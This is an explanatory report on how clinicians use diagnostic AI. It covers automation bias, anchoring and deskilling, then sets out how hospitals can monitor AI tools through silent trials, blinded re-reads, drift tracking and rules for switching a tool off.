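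Radiologists remain divided over whether AI can read chest X-rays autonomously. In a debate reported in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* (2026), 31.6% of respondents sided with Saurabh Jha of the University of Pennsylvania, who argued that it can, because doctors no longer use these X-rays for diagnosis, so reading them no longer requires a medical degree. Another speaker, Gefter, defended shared reading in AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, arguing that AI and radiologists make different mistakes. Whether shared reading is worth the radiologist's time depends on how often the AI clears an X-ray with a finding that a radiologist would notice and the patient would need to know about.

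## How do clinicians respond when the AI gives advice or withholds it?

A clinician's review makes the final diagnosis more accurate when the clinician can check the AI's answer quickly or knows something that the AI doesn't. Without either advantage, review often doesn't improve accuracy and can reduce it. For example, the senior readers in the GEMINI breast screening study could dismiss many false alarms by comparing the marked area with earlier mammograms, but a physician who receives a written diagnosis from a language model has no similarly quick way to check it.

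The effect of a review depends on how often the clinician changes the AI's wrong answers and its right ones:

Change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × r

Here a is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its wrong answers that the clinician corrects, and r is the share of its right answers that the clinician overturns. As the AI becomes more accurate, the clinician has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to overturn by mistake. For example, suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. If the clinician corrects 4 of the 10 wrong answers but overturns 5 of the 90 right ones, accuracy falls to 89%.

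### Giving good advice too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how 227 professional radiologists used AI predictions when reading chest X-rays of past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included the referring doctor's reason for the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, an image model published in 2019, gave a probability for each possible finding. In one version of the experiment, radiologists read the same patients' X-rays under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers.

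The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The predictions raised accuracy when the AI's confidence was very high or the radiologist was unsure, but lowered it when the AI's confidence was low or the radiologist was confident.

The radiologists moved their own estimates towards the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how people combine evidence, and in the one that fitted best, the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which is called automation neglect, and they treated it as independent of their own opinion, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

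Automation neglect alone would not make anyone less accurate. In an invented example, a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, which is odds of 0.25. The AI's result, taken as independent evidence, should multiply those odds by 9, raising the probability to 69%. A radiologist who gives the result half the proper weight multiplies the odds by 3 (the square root of 9) and arrives at 43%, which is too low but closer to 69% than the original 20%.

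If the AI's result comes mostly from a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, it should multiply the odds by only 1.5, which gives a probability of 27%. A radiologist who still multiplies by 3 again arrives at 43%, which is further from 27% than the original 20%. So a radiologist can undervalue the AI and still make a less accurate estimate with it than without it.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, but that many more should go to a radiologist with AI advice if radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly. Rajpurkar, a coauthor, argues for separating the roles of radiologist and AI. Because most chest findings have no definitive test, the experiment measured agreement with the combined opinions of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI it used is now several years old.

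### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the opposite mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for suspicion of cancer. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

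| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Because the comparison is between good and bad advice, the gap also includes any help the good advice gave. The overall harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. On these figures, inexperienced readers would rate 62% of mammograms correctly if 30% of the suggestions were wrong, as in the main part of the experiment, but 77% if only 5% were. No group read unaided, so it is unclear whether either figure is better than reading without AI. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their ratings.

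A larger study by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) did measure accuracy without AI. It used written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of oxygen or build-up of carbon dioxide. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states to see AI predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. Two of the nine cases came without AI to establish each clinician's baseline, according to Physician's Weekly (2023).

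*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) describes a study in which researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models. Standard predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. If a hospital's AI gave a mixture of the two, it would lower accuracy overall once more than about 28% of cases received biased predictions.

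Explanations of the AI's output did not restore the accuracy that clinicians lost when using biased models, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that the AI had used. For the biased models these were plainly irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so the explanations should have exposed the bias. Any safety plan that relies on clinicians to notice faulty reasoning therefore has a serious problem.

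Training may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received a language model's suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it. Langlotz may still be right that clinicians need better training, but a general course is unlikely to solve the problem. The problem is also not unique to AI, since in another experiment in the review, the same wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert.

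### Staying with the first answer

Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer a person reaches or sees. A physician who anchors on their own diagnosis will neglect the AI's, while a physician who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on that.

In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 physicians worked through up to six complex written cases. Half had their usual reference materials, and the other half also had GPT-4. Expert raters scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Anchoring is one possible explanation for why physicians with GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone and little better than physicians without it.

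Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians anchored on their first list of possible diagnoses and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, and that some asked the model poor questions. Their trial measured neither, so it can't show how much of the 16-point gap between GPT-4 and its users came from anchoring. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, whether physicians saw the AI's analysis before or after answering made no clear difference to their scores.

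### When the AI withholds its answer

Simulations of deferral usually assume that an AI that withholds its doubtful predictions leaves clinicians no worse off than if they had no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* with 259 clinicians in nine US states, again using cases of acute respiratory failure.

Each clinician diagnosed and chose treatments for three patients without AI and six with it. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, and the AI gave each condition a score from 0 to 100. Of the AI's 135 predictions, the researchers picked out 28, nearly all of them wrong. One group of clinicians saw these predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" instead, along with the AI's scores for the patient's other conditions. The table covers only the conditions for which the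 AI's prediction was bad.

| | No AI | Wrong AI advice | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Share of real conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Share of absent conditions diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Abstention restored most of the lost accuracy but changed the kind of error clinicians made. Among 100 patients with a condition, they would miss 46 when the AI abstained, compared with 39 when they had no AI, an increase of 18%. Among 100 without it, they would wrongly diagnose 21 instead of 27. Clinicians behaved as if they had raised their threshold for making a diagnosis. The increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but missed treatments, such as not giving antibiotics for pneumonia, rose by a statistically significant 35% compared with no AI.

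The most likely explanation is that clinicians took a withheld score to mean that the AI had found nothing. That would be a mistake in this experiment, where roughly half of the conditions with a withheld score were present, though it would be reasonable with most imaging software, which marks only what it finds. The clinicians had even passed a check confirming they understood that the AI was giving no opinion.

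The screen layout may have added to the problem, since clinicians who see a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia think of heart failure more easily. Jabbour and colleagues also found that clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained. They suggest that this may have pushed clinicians into slower reasoning, which is not always more accurate.

An eye-tracking study in Sánchez's review shows a similar effect in breast screening. Ten NHS readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI marks. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the fall is large. It suggests that readers are less likely to look further when the AI leaves a scan unmarked, even though the software has given no explicit negative result.

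Jabbour and colleagues used the correct answers to decide which predictions to withhold. Without those answers, a real system would sometimes show bad advice and hide good advice, so its results would probably be worse. The experiment did not test two possible remedies. One is to ask clinicians to judge every condition before any score appears. The other is to withhold all of a patient's scores if one is unreliable, so that no condition stands out, though this would also withhold useful advice.

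### Learning or deference?

Clinicians may behave differently after years of using the same software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, signed by 389 radiologists in one US health system. The health system introduced the AI at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area. Other scans keep their place and get a grey mark.

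Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off.

Large differences between radiologists persisted after five years. Some rejected half of the AI's positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them. Female radiologists were 6 percentage points less likely than male radiologists to reject a positive result, and experience made no clear difference. Radiologists who moved the pointer over about a quarter of the alerts agreed with the AI's positive results most often, at 91%. Agreement was 81% both among those who rarely moved the pointer over alerts and among those who did so for nearly half of them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who rarely did so bypassed the AI, while those who did so most often examined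 its findings closely. If so, it is hard to tell from a radiologist's rejection rate alone how carefully they use the AI.

The fall in the rejection rate from 30% to 12% has two plausible explanations. Radiologists may have learned from later results that many of the alerts they rejected were right, or they may have got used to deferring to the AI. We can't tell which from the rejection rate alone, as an invented example shows. Suppose the AI marks 100 scans as positive, and 85 of them show a real clot.

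| | First year | Second year, if radiologists learned | Second year, if they deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clots rejected, of 85 | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| False alarms rejected, of 15 | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| Total rejected | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Radiologists' errors | 21 | 3 | 17 |

If the radiologists have learned when to trust the AI, they stop rejecting real clots but still catch the same false alarms. If they simply defer to it more, they accept 10 false alarms instead of 3, and more people take blood thinners for clots they don't have. Their total errors still fall because the AI is usually right, so growing deference can improve accuracy while weakening the check on the AI's mistakes.

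To separate the two, researchers need to know which alerts were correct. Specialists could re-read a random sample of AI-positive scans from each year, without seeing the AI's result or the original report. A software update that made the AI less accurate would offer another test, because radiologists who had learned to judge it should start rejecting more alerts. Researchers would also have to account for the developer's improvements to the interface during the study.

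The existing data can't settle whether radiologists are right when they diagnose a clot that the AI does not detect. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. When the first scan had produced this kind of disagreement, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot on 54% of the repeat scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, but treatment may also have cleared the clot. Doctors also choose whom to scan again, so these patients are not typical.

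Death rates stayed about the same after the AI was introduced, which is reassuring, but a modest rise in wrong diagnoses would not show up in them. For scans with a clot, the time from order to diagnosis rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider this consistent with a longer review of the AI's findings, but the increase is weak evidence of that because the time includes waiting as well as reading.

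### AI alone against physicians

The argument against human review is strongest when the AI is much more accurate than the reviewer. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents play the parts of a panel of doctors. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system was right on 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the system was right on 80.3% and the physicians on 46.8%. The physicians could consult reference materials.

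*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same system, describes the simulation. The physician or the AI chooses which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the case file and reveals information on request. Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy on the hard cases comes from the underlying language model. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt correctly diagnosed 78.9% of them.

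With these figures, the review formula implies that a physician who overturned 10% of the AI's right answers on the hard cases would have to correct about half of its wrong ones to match the accuracy of the AI alone. Generalists solve 36% of such cases themselves, so they are unlikely to manage this, especially if the cases the AI gets wrong are also the hardest for people. On the emergency cases, the physician would have to correct about 41% of the wrong answers. Physicians solved 47% of these cases, so review might come close to matching the AI's accuracy.

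The published comparison had physicians and the AI work separately, so it doesn't measure what happens when a physician reviews the AI's answer. Goh's trial is closer because it gave physicians GPT-4, and they scored well below GPT-4 alone. But they used the model as a reference, and nobody asked them to accept or correct a finished diagnosis.

The simulations also leave out much of what a physician can contribute. Specialists or teams usually handle such complex cases, according to UA.News, but the physicians in the study worked alone. More importantly, the physician and the AI had only the information the Gatekeeper provided. A physician at the bedside can see that a patient is struggling to breathe or hear that the patient's account has changed. Agarwal's radiologists became more accurate when they had the clinical history, so such information can matter. A reviewer who has it when the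 AI doesn't will correct more errors than the simulation suggests.

Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that the emergency cases cover only admitted patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. This leaves out people whom a doctor could safely send home, so the study can't show how often the AI would alarm them unnecessarily. Clinicians who checked 71 of the records behind these cases corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, so some of the diagnoses that the study counts as correct may be wrong. If the file lacked an answer, the Gatekeeper could also make one up.

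Diagnostic accuracy also doesn't measure everything a reviewer is meant to do. A physician who left most wrong diagnoses unchanged but stopped a few dangerous treatments could protect patients without improving accuracy.

Another study in *Science*, by Brodeur and colleagues, used notes from 76 real cases at a Boston emergency department. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that an OpenAI model, o1-preview, gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67% of them, compared with 55% and 50% for two senior physicians. Because the cases were real, it is harder to attribute the AI's advantage to invented answers or unusual puzzles. But the AI worked only from the triage notes, so the study provides little evidence of how it would compare with a physician who can also examine the patient.

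The evidence suggests that when diagnosing from a written file, a generalist who freely overrides a strong AI will make more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. This evidence doesn't justify removing the physician from the bedside. Microsoft plans to test its system with consenting patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, alongside their usual care. Inc. Russia reports that Google has already tested its AMIE system in real urgent-care visits while doctors watched. To measure how much physician review helps, such studies would need to record the AI's diagnosis before the physician sees it, every change the physician makes, and what the patient turned out to have.

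### Loss of skill

A clinician can catch the AI's mistakes only while they can still diagnose without it. The best-known evidence that clinicians may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible adenomas on the live video, which are growths that may turn into cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards, when they were using AI for other patients. The fall remained after adjusting for other factors, and Sánchez reports its 95% confidence interval as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

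The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the fall. It compared two periods and had no control group of doctors who never used AI. The season, differences in the patients or other changes at the centres could have contributed. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss would last. If the AI was responsible, the doctors may still have had the skill but searched less carefully because they had got used to the marks.

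A Norwegian trial found no clear drop in doctors' detection of polyps (growths on the bowel wall) after they stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
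|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its original rate, once adjusted for differences between patients. The inexperienced doctors' detection rate had risen with the AI's marks, but this gain apparently did not last, so the marks did not clearly teach them to find more polyps unaided.

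This does not contradict the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

The trial could also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm. In a randomised trial that Sánchez cites, much of the benefit of AI came from finding small adenomas, so doctors who had become worse at finding them could still score well on this measure.

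Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after a hospital introduced the technology. But doctors may have improved with practice over those three years, which could hide a loss caused by the AI. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year or more and regularly test both groups unaided. Including some doctors who use AI only after their own inspection would show whether that habit protects their skill.

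## How can a hospital tell whether the arrangement is still working?

A hospital has to keep checking the AI's results and the clinicians' diagnoses against independent evidence, such as later tests or a reading by a second radiologist who has seen neither. Staff often notice technical faults within days, because the AI stops producing results or suddenly flags far more scans. A fall in sensitivity can go unnoticed for a year or more, because few patients have the disease and a missed case looks like any other normal result.

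### A silent trial on local patients

The hospital starts checking the AI before anyone relies on it, by running it silently on every scan without showing clinicians the results. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital system in which every model goes through this stage before clinicians see its results. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends that practices test images of varying quality from a range of machines, and that they agree beforehand on what counts as acceptable performance. A hospital that sets its standard after seeing the results may be tempted to accept whatever it has bought.

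A silent trial at 12 London screening sites showed that the AI's threshold was badly set. Kelly and colleagues had chosen it using scans from around 2016, but the trial began in late 2023. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers wanted the AI's recall rate to stay within two percentage points of the readers' rate, so they adjusted the threshold after about two weeks. The AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, while the readers recalled 4.7% at both services, which left the second service still well outside the target.

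The recall rate is available immediately, but it can't show how many cancers the AI misses. The whole London trial included only 73 cancers found at screening. A hospital testing for a rare disease should therefore also test the AI on older scans with known diagnoses, preferably from the machines the hospital uses now.

### Alerts, reviewers and records

The silent trial also shows how many alerts to expect. In a hypothetical example, a department reads 200 chest X-rays a day, and its reviewer has time for 12 disagreement flags. The department chooses a threshold that would have produced an average of 8 flags a day during the trial. It needs the slack because chance alone will push the count above 12 on about one day in 16. The Hungarian screening provider in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* also raised its threshold before routine use because of staff capacity.

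A limit on alerts shouldn't hide the alerts that exceed it. If the software shows only the 12 highest-scoring disagreements, nobody reviews the 13th or notices if the total doubles. It is safer to count every disagreement, pass the extra ones to a deputy and investigate if the total stays above the limit for several days.

One named person should be responsible for reviewing disagreements, with cover for nights and holidays. For each disagreement, the hospital needs to record the software version, the threshold, the AI's result, the clinician's first opinion, the final decision and the reason for it, and what later tests found. The later test findings are the hardest to collect and the most useful, because the number of overrides alone doesn't show whether clinicians are catching the AI's mistakes or rejecting good advice.

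Software should create most of this record automatically. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025), one radiologist objected to relying on a button that lets users agree or disagree with the AI, saying, "that's not monitoring, that's alert reporting". Some people never click the button, and those who do tend to report errors but not correct results.

### Why agreement can mislead

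Agreement between a clinician and the AI is some evidence that both are right if the clinician read the scan without seeing the AI's answer. Otherwise, the clinician may simply have accepted that answer.

In an invented example, clinicians are always right when they read alone, but they accept 80% of the AI's wrong answers when they see those answers first. A software update then doubles the AI's errors.

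| | AI errors per 1,000 scans | Agreement if clinicians read first | Agreement if they see the AI's answer first | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50 | 95% | 99% | 40 |
| After the update | 100 | 90% | 98% | 80 |

The independent readings show a fall of five percentage points, but the ordinary readings show a fall of only one. A department could easily dismiss the smaller fall as chance, even though clinicians are now accepting twice as many errors. For the same reason, the rise in agreement that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues observed over two years of AI use doesn't establish whether diagnoses improved.

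High agreement can also hide missed cases when the problem is rare. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an AI that checks clinical notes for a safety problem. In each of two sets of 100 notes, the AI agrees with clinicians on 90 and misses five unsafe notes. Its sensitivity is 90% in the set with 50 unsafe notes but zero in the set with only five.

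One remedy is delayed display, in which the clinician records an opinion before the AI's result appears. Disagreement flags already work this way. Where clinicians normally see AI marks while reading, the hospital could delay the marks on a random 5% of scans. It would also have to hide other clues to the AI's result, such as the scan's place in the queue or a tag marking it as normal.

The other remedy is to have a second radiologist re-read randomly chosen scans without seeing the AI's result or the original report. This tests both the AI and the clinician's final decision, but the second radiologist can also be wrong. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) reports a study in which 51 high-school students looked for arthritis in knee X-rays. AI help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when the correct answers came from the labels in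 a public database. When the answers came from a panel of one radiologist and two trainees, accuracy went from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The second comparison left out 23 of the 50 X-rays, which the panel had found too ambiguous to classify. Reviewers in a hospital should also be able to answer "uncertain", so that doubtful scans don't count as errors by the AI or the clinician.

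### Scans that both called normal

A log of flags and overrides, like the flags, leaves out any case that both the AI and the clinician missed. If clinicians start to rely on the AI's negative results, they will disagree with it less often and share more of its misses, so the log will appear to show improvement even though care is getting worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing a random sample of the cases on which the AI and the clinician agreed.

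The size of that sample depends on the miss rate the hospital wants to rule out. If a share p of the agreed normals contain a missed case, the chance of finding none in n random reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so:

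p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If reviewers find no misses in 300 cases, the miss rate is probably below 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 reviews without a miss, or 12 every working day for a year. If the reviewers find one miss, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, where n is the number of reviews, so the hospital would need about 4,700 reviews to rule out the same rate. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every miss. If they recognise only 80%, the hospital would need 3,750 reviews without a miss instead of 3,000.

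A good department can easily fail this test. In the earlier worked example with overlapping errors, about one agreed normal in 1,300 contained a missed case. That is better than 1 in 1,000, but a sample of 3,000 agreed normals would contain 2.3 misses on average, and only about one such sample in ten would contain none.

Reviewers would find more misses per hour by choosing scans that scored just below the threshold. This is a good way to find patients who need help, but it exaggerates the overall miss rate, so Abou Mrad and colleagues advise analysing high-risk samples separately from random ones.

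### Drift

Drift is a change in an AI system's accuracy as patients, equipment or software change. A new scanner can cause drift even if its images look fine to a radiologist. In Kelly and colleagues' set of older mammograms, the AI recalled 6.3% of women scanned on one Hologic machine and 10.9% of those scanned on a newer model from the same company. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the AI's recall rate could plausibly rise by more than half when a service replaces its machines.

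*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a different fault at the Mayo Clinic, in software that outlines arteries in the head and neck so that specialists can build 3D models. During 2024, the software increasingly failed to produce any result. Staff reported the failures one by one, and each looked unique. Only the annual review showed that most came from a new type of CT scanner, whose very large images and thin slices caused the failures. The monthly failure rate had been rising for much of the year, while the long-run average stayed below 5%.

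Software can change too. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of AI-written clinical notes in which another AI judged whether suspected errors were real. Changing only that AI's instructions raised the share it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A supplier can also update the language model inside a product without renaming the product. Hospitals can detect such changes by keeping a fixed set of cases with known diagnoses and running the AI on them after every update. If its answers on those cases change, the software has changed. If only its results on current patients change, the cause is more likely to be the patients or the scanners.

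Hospitals can watch for drift without knowing any diagnoses. Suppose an AI normally flags 5% of 2,000 scans a week, or 100. If nothing changed, the count would fall between about 71 and 129 in 99.7% of weeks, so a count of 140 would be worth investigating. A hospital tracking 50 such counts for different machines and patient groups would get about seven false alarms a year. Those limits are three standard deviations from the average, and limits of two would produce over 100 false alarms. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals should use tests with known error rates like these instead of occasional manual checks.

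Newer systems automate some of this work. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues found it feasible to track image quality, the spread of AI scores and agreement with clinicians in real time. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes a group of models that assesses a commercial brain-bleed detector on every scan, without needing the correct diagnosis or access to the detector's inner workings. These models can flag doubtful results for review. However, they may all miss the same faint bleed, so their agreement can't replace blinded human review.

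### Results by machine and patient group

An acceptable average can hide a serious failure in one group. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial AI on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine, first with the same threshold for all three and then with a threshold chosen for each.

| Sensitivity | All machines | Siemens | GE | Philips |
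|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading without AI | 88.5% | 83.8% | 95.2% | 94.3% |
| AI with one threshold | 83.8% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| AI with a threshold for each machine | 85.4% | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

With a single threshold, the AI missed 12 of the 35 cancers on the Philips machine. The separate thresholds caught four of those and cut the share of all scans flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%. But sensitivity on the Philips machine was still far below that of double reading, and Blum and colleagues think withdrawing the AI from some machines is a reasonable option. They chose and tested the thresholds on the same scans, so the improvement may be smaller in practice. With only 35 cancers, the Philips figures are imprecise.

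A hospital could have spotted this problem long before it had 35 cancers to count. The AI flagged 5.0% of Philips scans and 23.5% of Siemens scans. At those rates, the first 200 scans from each machine would produce about 10 flags for Philips and 47 for Siemens, a gap far too wide to be chance.

Measuring sensitivity in each patient group takes much longer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring the AI's sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group. They equate this to 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at their own rate of about 8 such cancers per 1,000 women, it would take 19,000 to 25,000. Few hospitals could examine that many women from a small ethnic group, and many don't record ethnicity reliably. Hospitals can still compare flag rates, failed scans and overrides between groups, and investigate large differences.

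### When to switch the AI off

A shutdown rule needs a number, a person with authority to act and a plan for working without the AI. The blinded sample can supply the number. Suppose a hospital accepts one miss per 1,000 agreed normals, so it expects 3 misses in a year's 3,000 reviews. It could pause the AI as soon as reviewers find an eighth miss that year. If the true rate is still 1 in 1,000, chance alone would trigger a pause in about one year in 100. If the rate has tripled, the rule would trigger a pause in about two years out of three.

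That is too slow for some faults. If the AI attaches results to the wrong patient or stops analysing scans that staff believe it has checked, the hospital should stop using it immediately. The American College of Radiology asks practices to decide who may take an AI offline. For children's scans, it also suggests rules for when to stop using the AI, for example if accuracy falls significantly or clinicians keep overriding the results.

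A hospital can stop using a tool for only some cases. Mayo blocked the oversized images that its artery software couldn't process and kept using the software on the rest while its team developed a new model.

Deciding who would take over the AI's work is harder. A service that adopted the AITIC trial's strategy of leaving low-risk mammograms unread would immediately need nearly three times as many readings if it had to switch the AI off. If it had already reduced its staff to match the lower workload, it would be under pressure to keep the AI running despite doubts about it.

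Staff also need to find out why a serious failure happened. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes reviewing AI failures in meetings adapted from those where surgeons discuss deaths and complications without blaming individuals. Ordinary incident reports often leave out the AI's version, its input and output, and what the user saw on screen, so the hospital must save these before the next update.

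### What hospitals do now

When Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe between April and June 2024, ten were not yet monitoring AI, mostly because their projects were still in early testing. The most common method was to compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand, and only one radiologist described using software to extract the findings from reports. The researchers had sought out people with experience of AI or an interest in it, so typical departments were probably doing less, though practice may have improved since.

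The radiologists complained mainly about a lack of time and staff. One had done the work unpaid, and another said the supplier had offered no advice on monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

Mayo's programme is much more developed. Its team monitors 17 algorithms that the clinic built, which together run over 10,000 times a week. Automatic alerts report technical failures every day, weekly charts show how often each algorithm ran, and a yearly review adds users' opinions. The weekly counts showed that two algorithms had stopped running. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to the scans, so the system no longer sent them to the AI. In the other, changes to the computer systems had disconnected the algorithm, and Mayo retired it because a suitable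 alternative was already in use.

Cook and colleagues' account is good evidence that routine monitoring catches technical faults, but it offers little evidence about missed diagnoses. Most of Mayo's algorithms outline organs or process images, and the paper doesn't report their diagnostic accuracy over time.

At its 2026 annual meeting, the American College of Radiology approved a practice parameter that asks practices to keep a list of every AI tool, report regularly on accuracy, drift and patient groups, and compare their results with a registry such as the college's own Assess-AI. According to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Assess-AI aims to collect data on how products perform in use, whereas the UK's Royal College of Radiologists lists products and where hospitals use them.

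The American college also runs ARCH-AI, a recognition scheme for imaging sites. According to AHRA, an association for imaging managers, sites earn recognition by attesting that they have suitable governance, testing and monitoring. Recognition is therefore weaker evidence than an outside inspection. A formal accreditation programme may follow, and the college's council is expected to approve it in spring 2027, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*.

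### Does monitoring use up the time saved?

In a large screening service, monitoring would use a small part of the time that AI saves. Kelly and colleagues simulated using AI as the second reader for 115,973 women. Arbitration readings rose by 60%, but total reading time still fell by 32%, equivalent to about 92,600 routine readings. Reading a blinded sample of 3,000 scans for monitoring would use about 3% of the time saved.

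A small service needs a sample of the same size, because sample size depends on the miss rate the service wants to rule out and hardly at all on the number of patients. If it saved readings at the same rate, a service that screens 10,000 women a year would save about 8,000 readings, and the sample would use up 38% of them. If Leiden's hospital let software clear normal chest X-rays unread, the software would clear about 3,450 to 4,600 a year, and re-reading 3,000 of them would use up most of the benefit.

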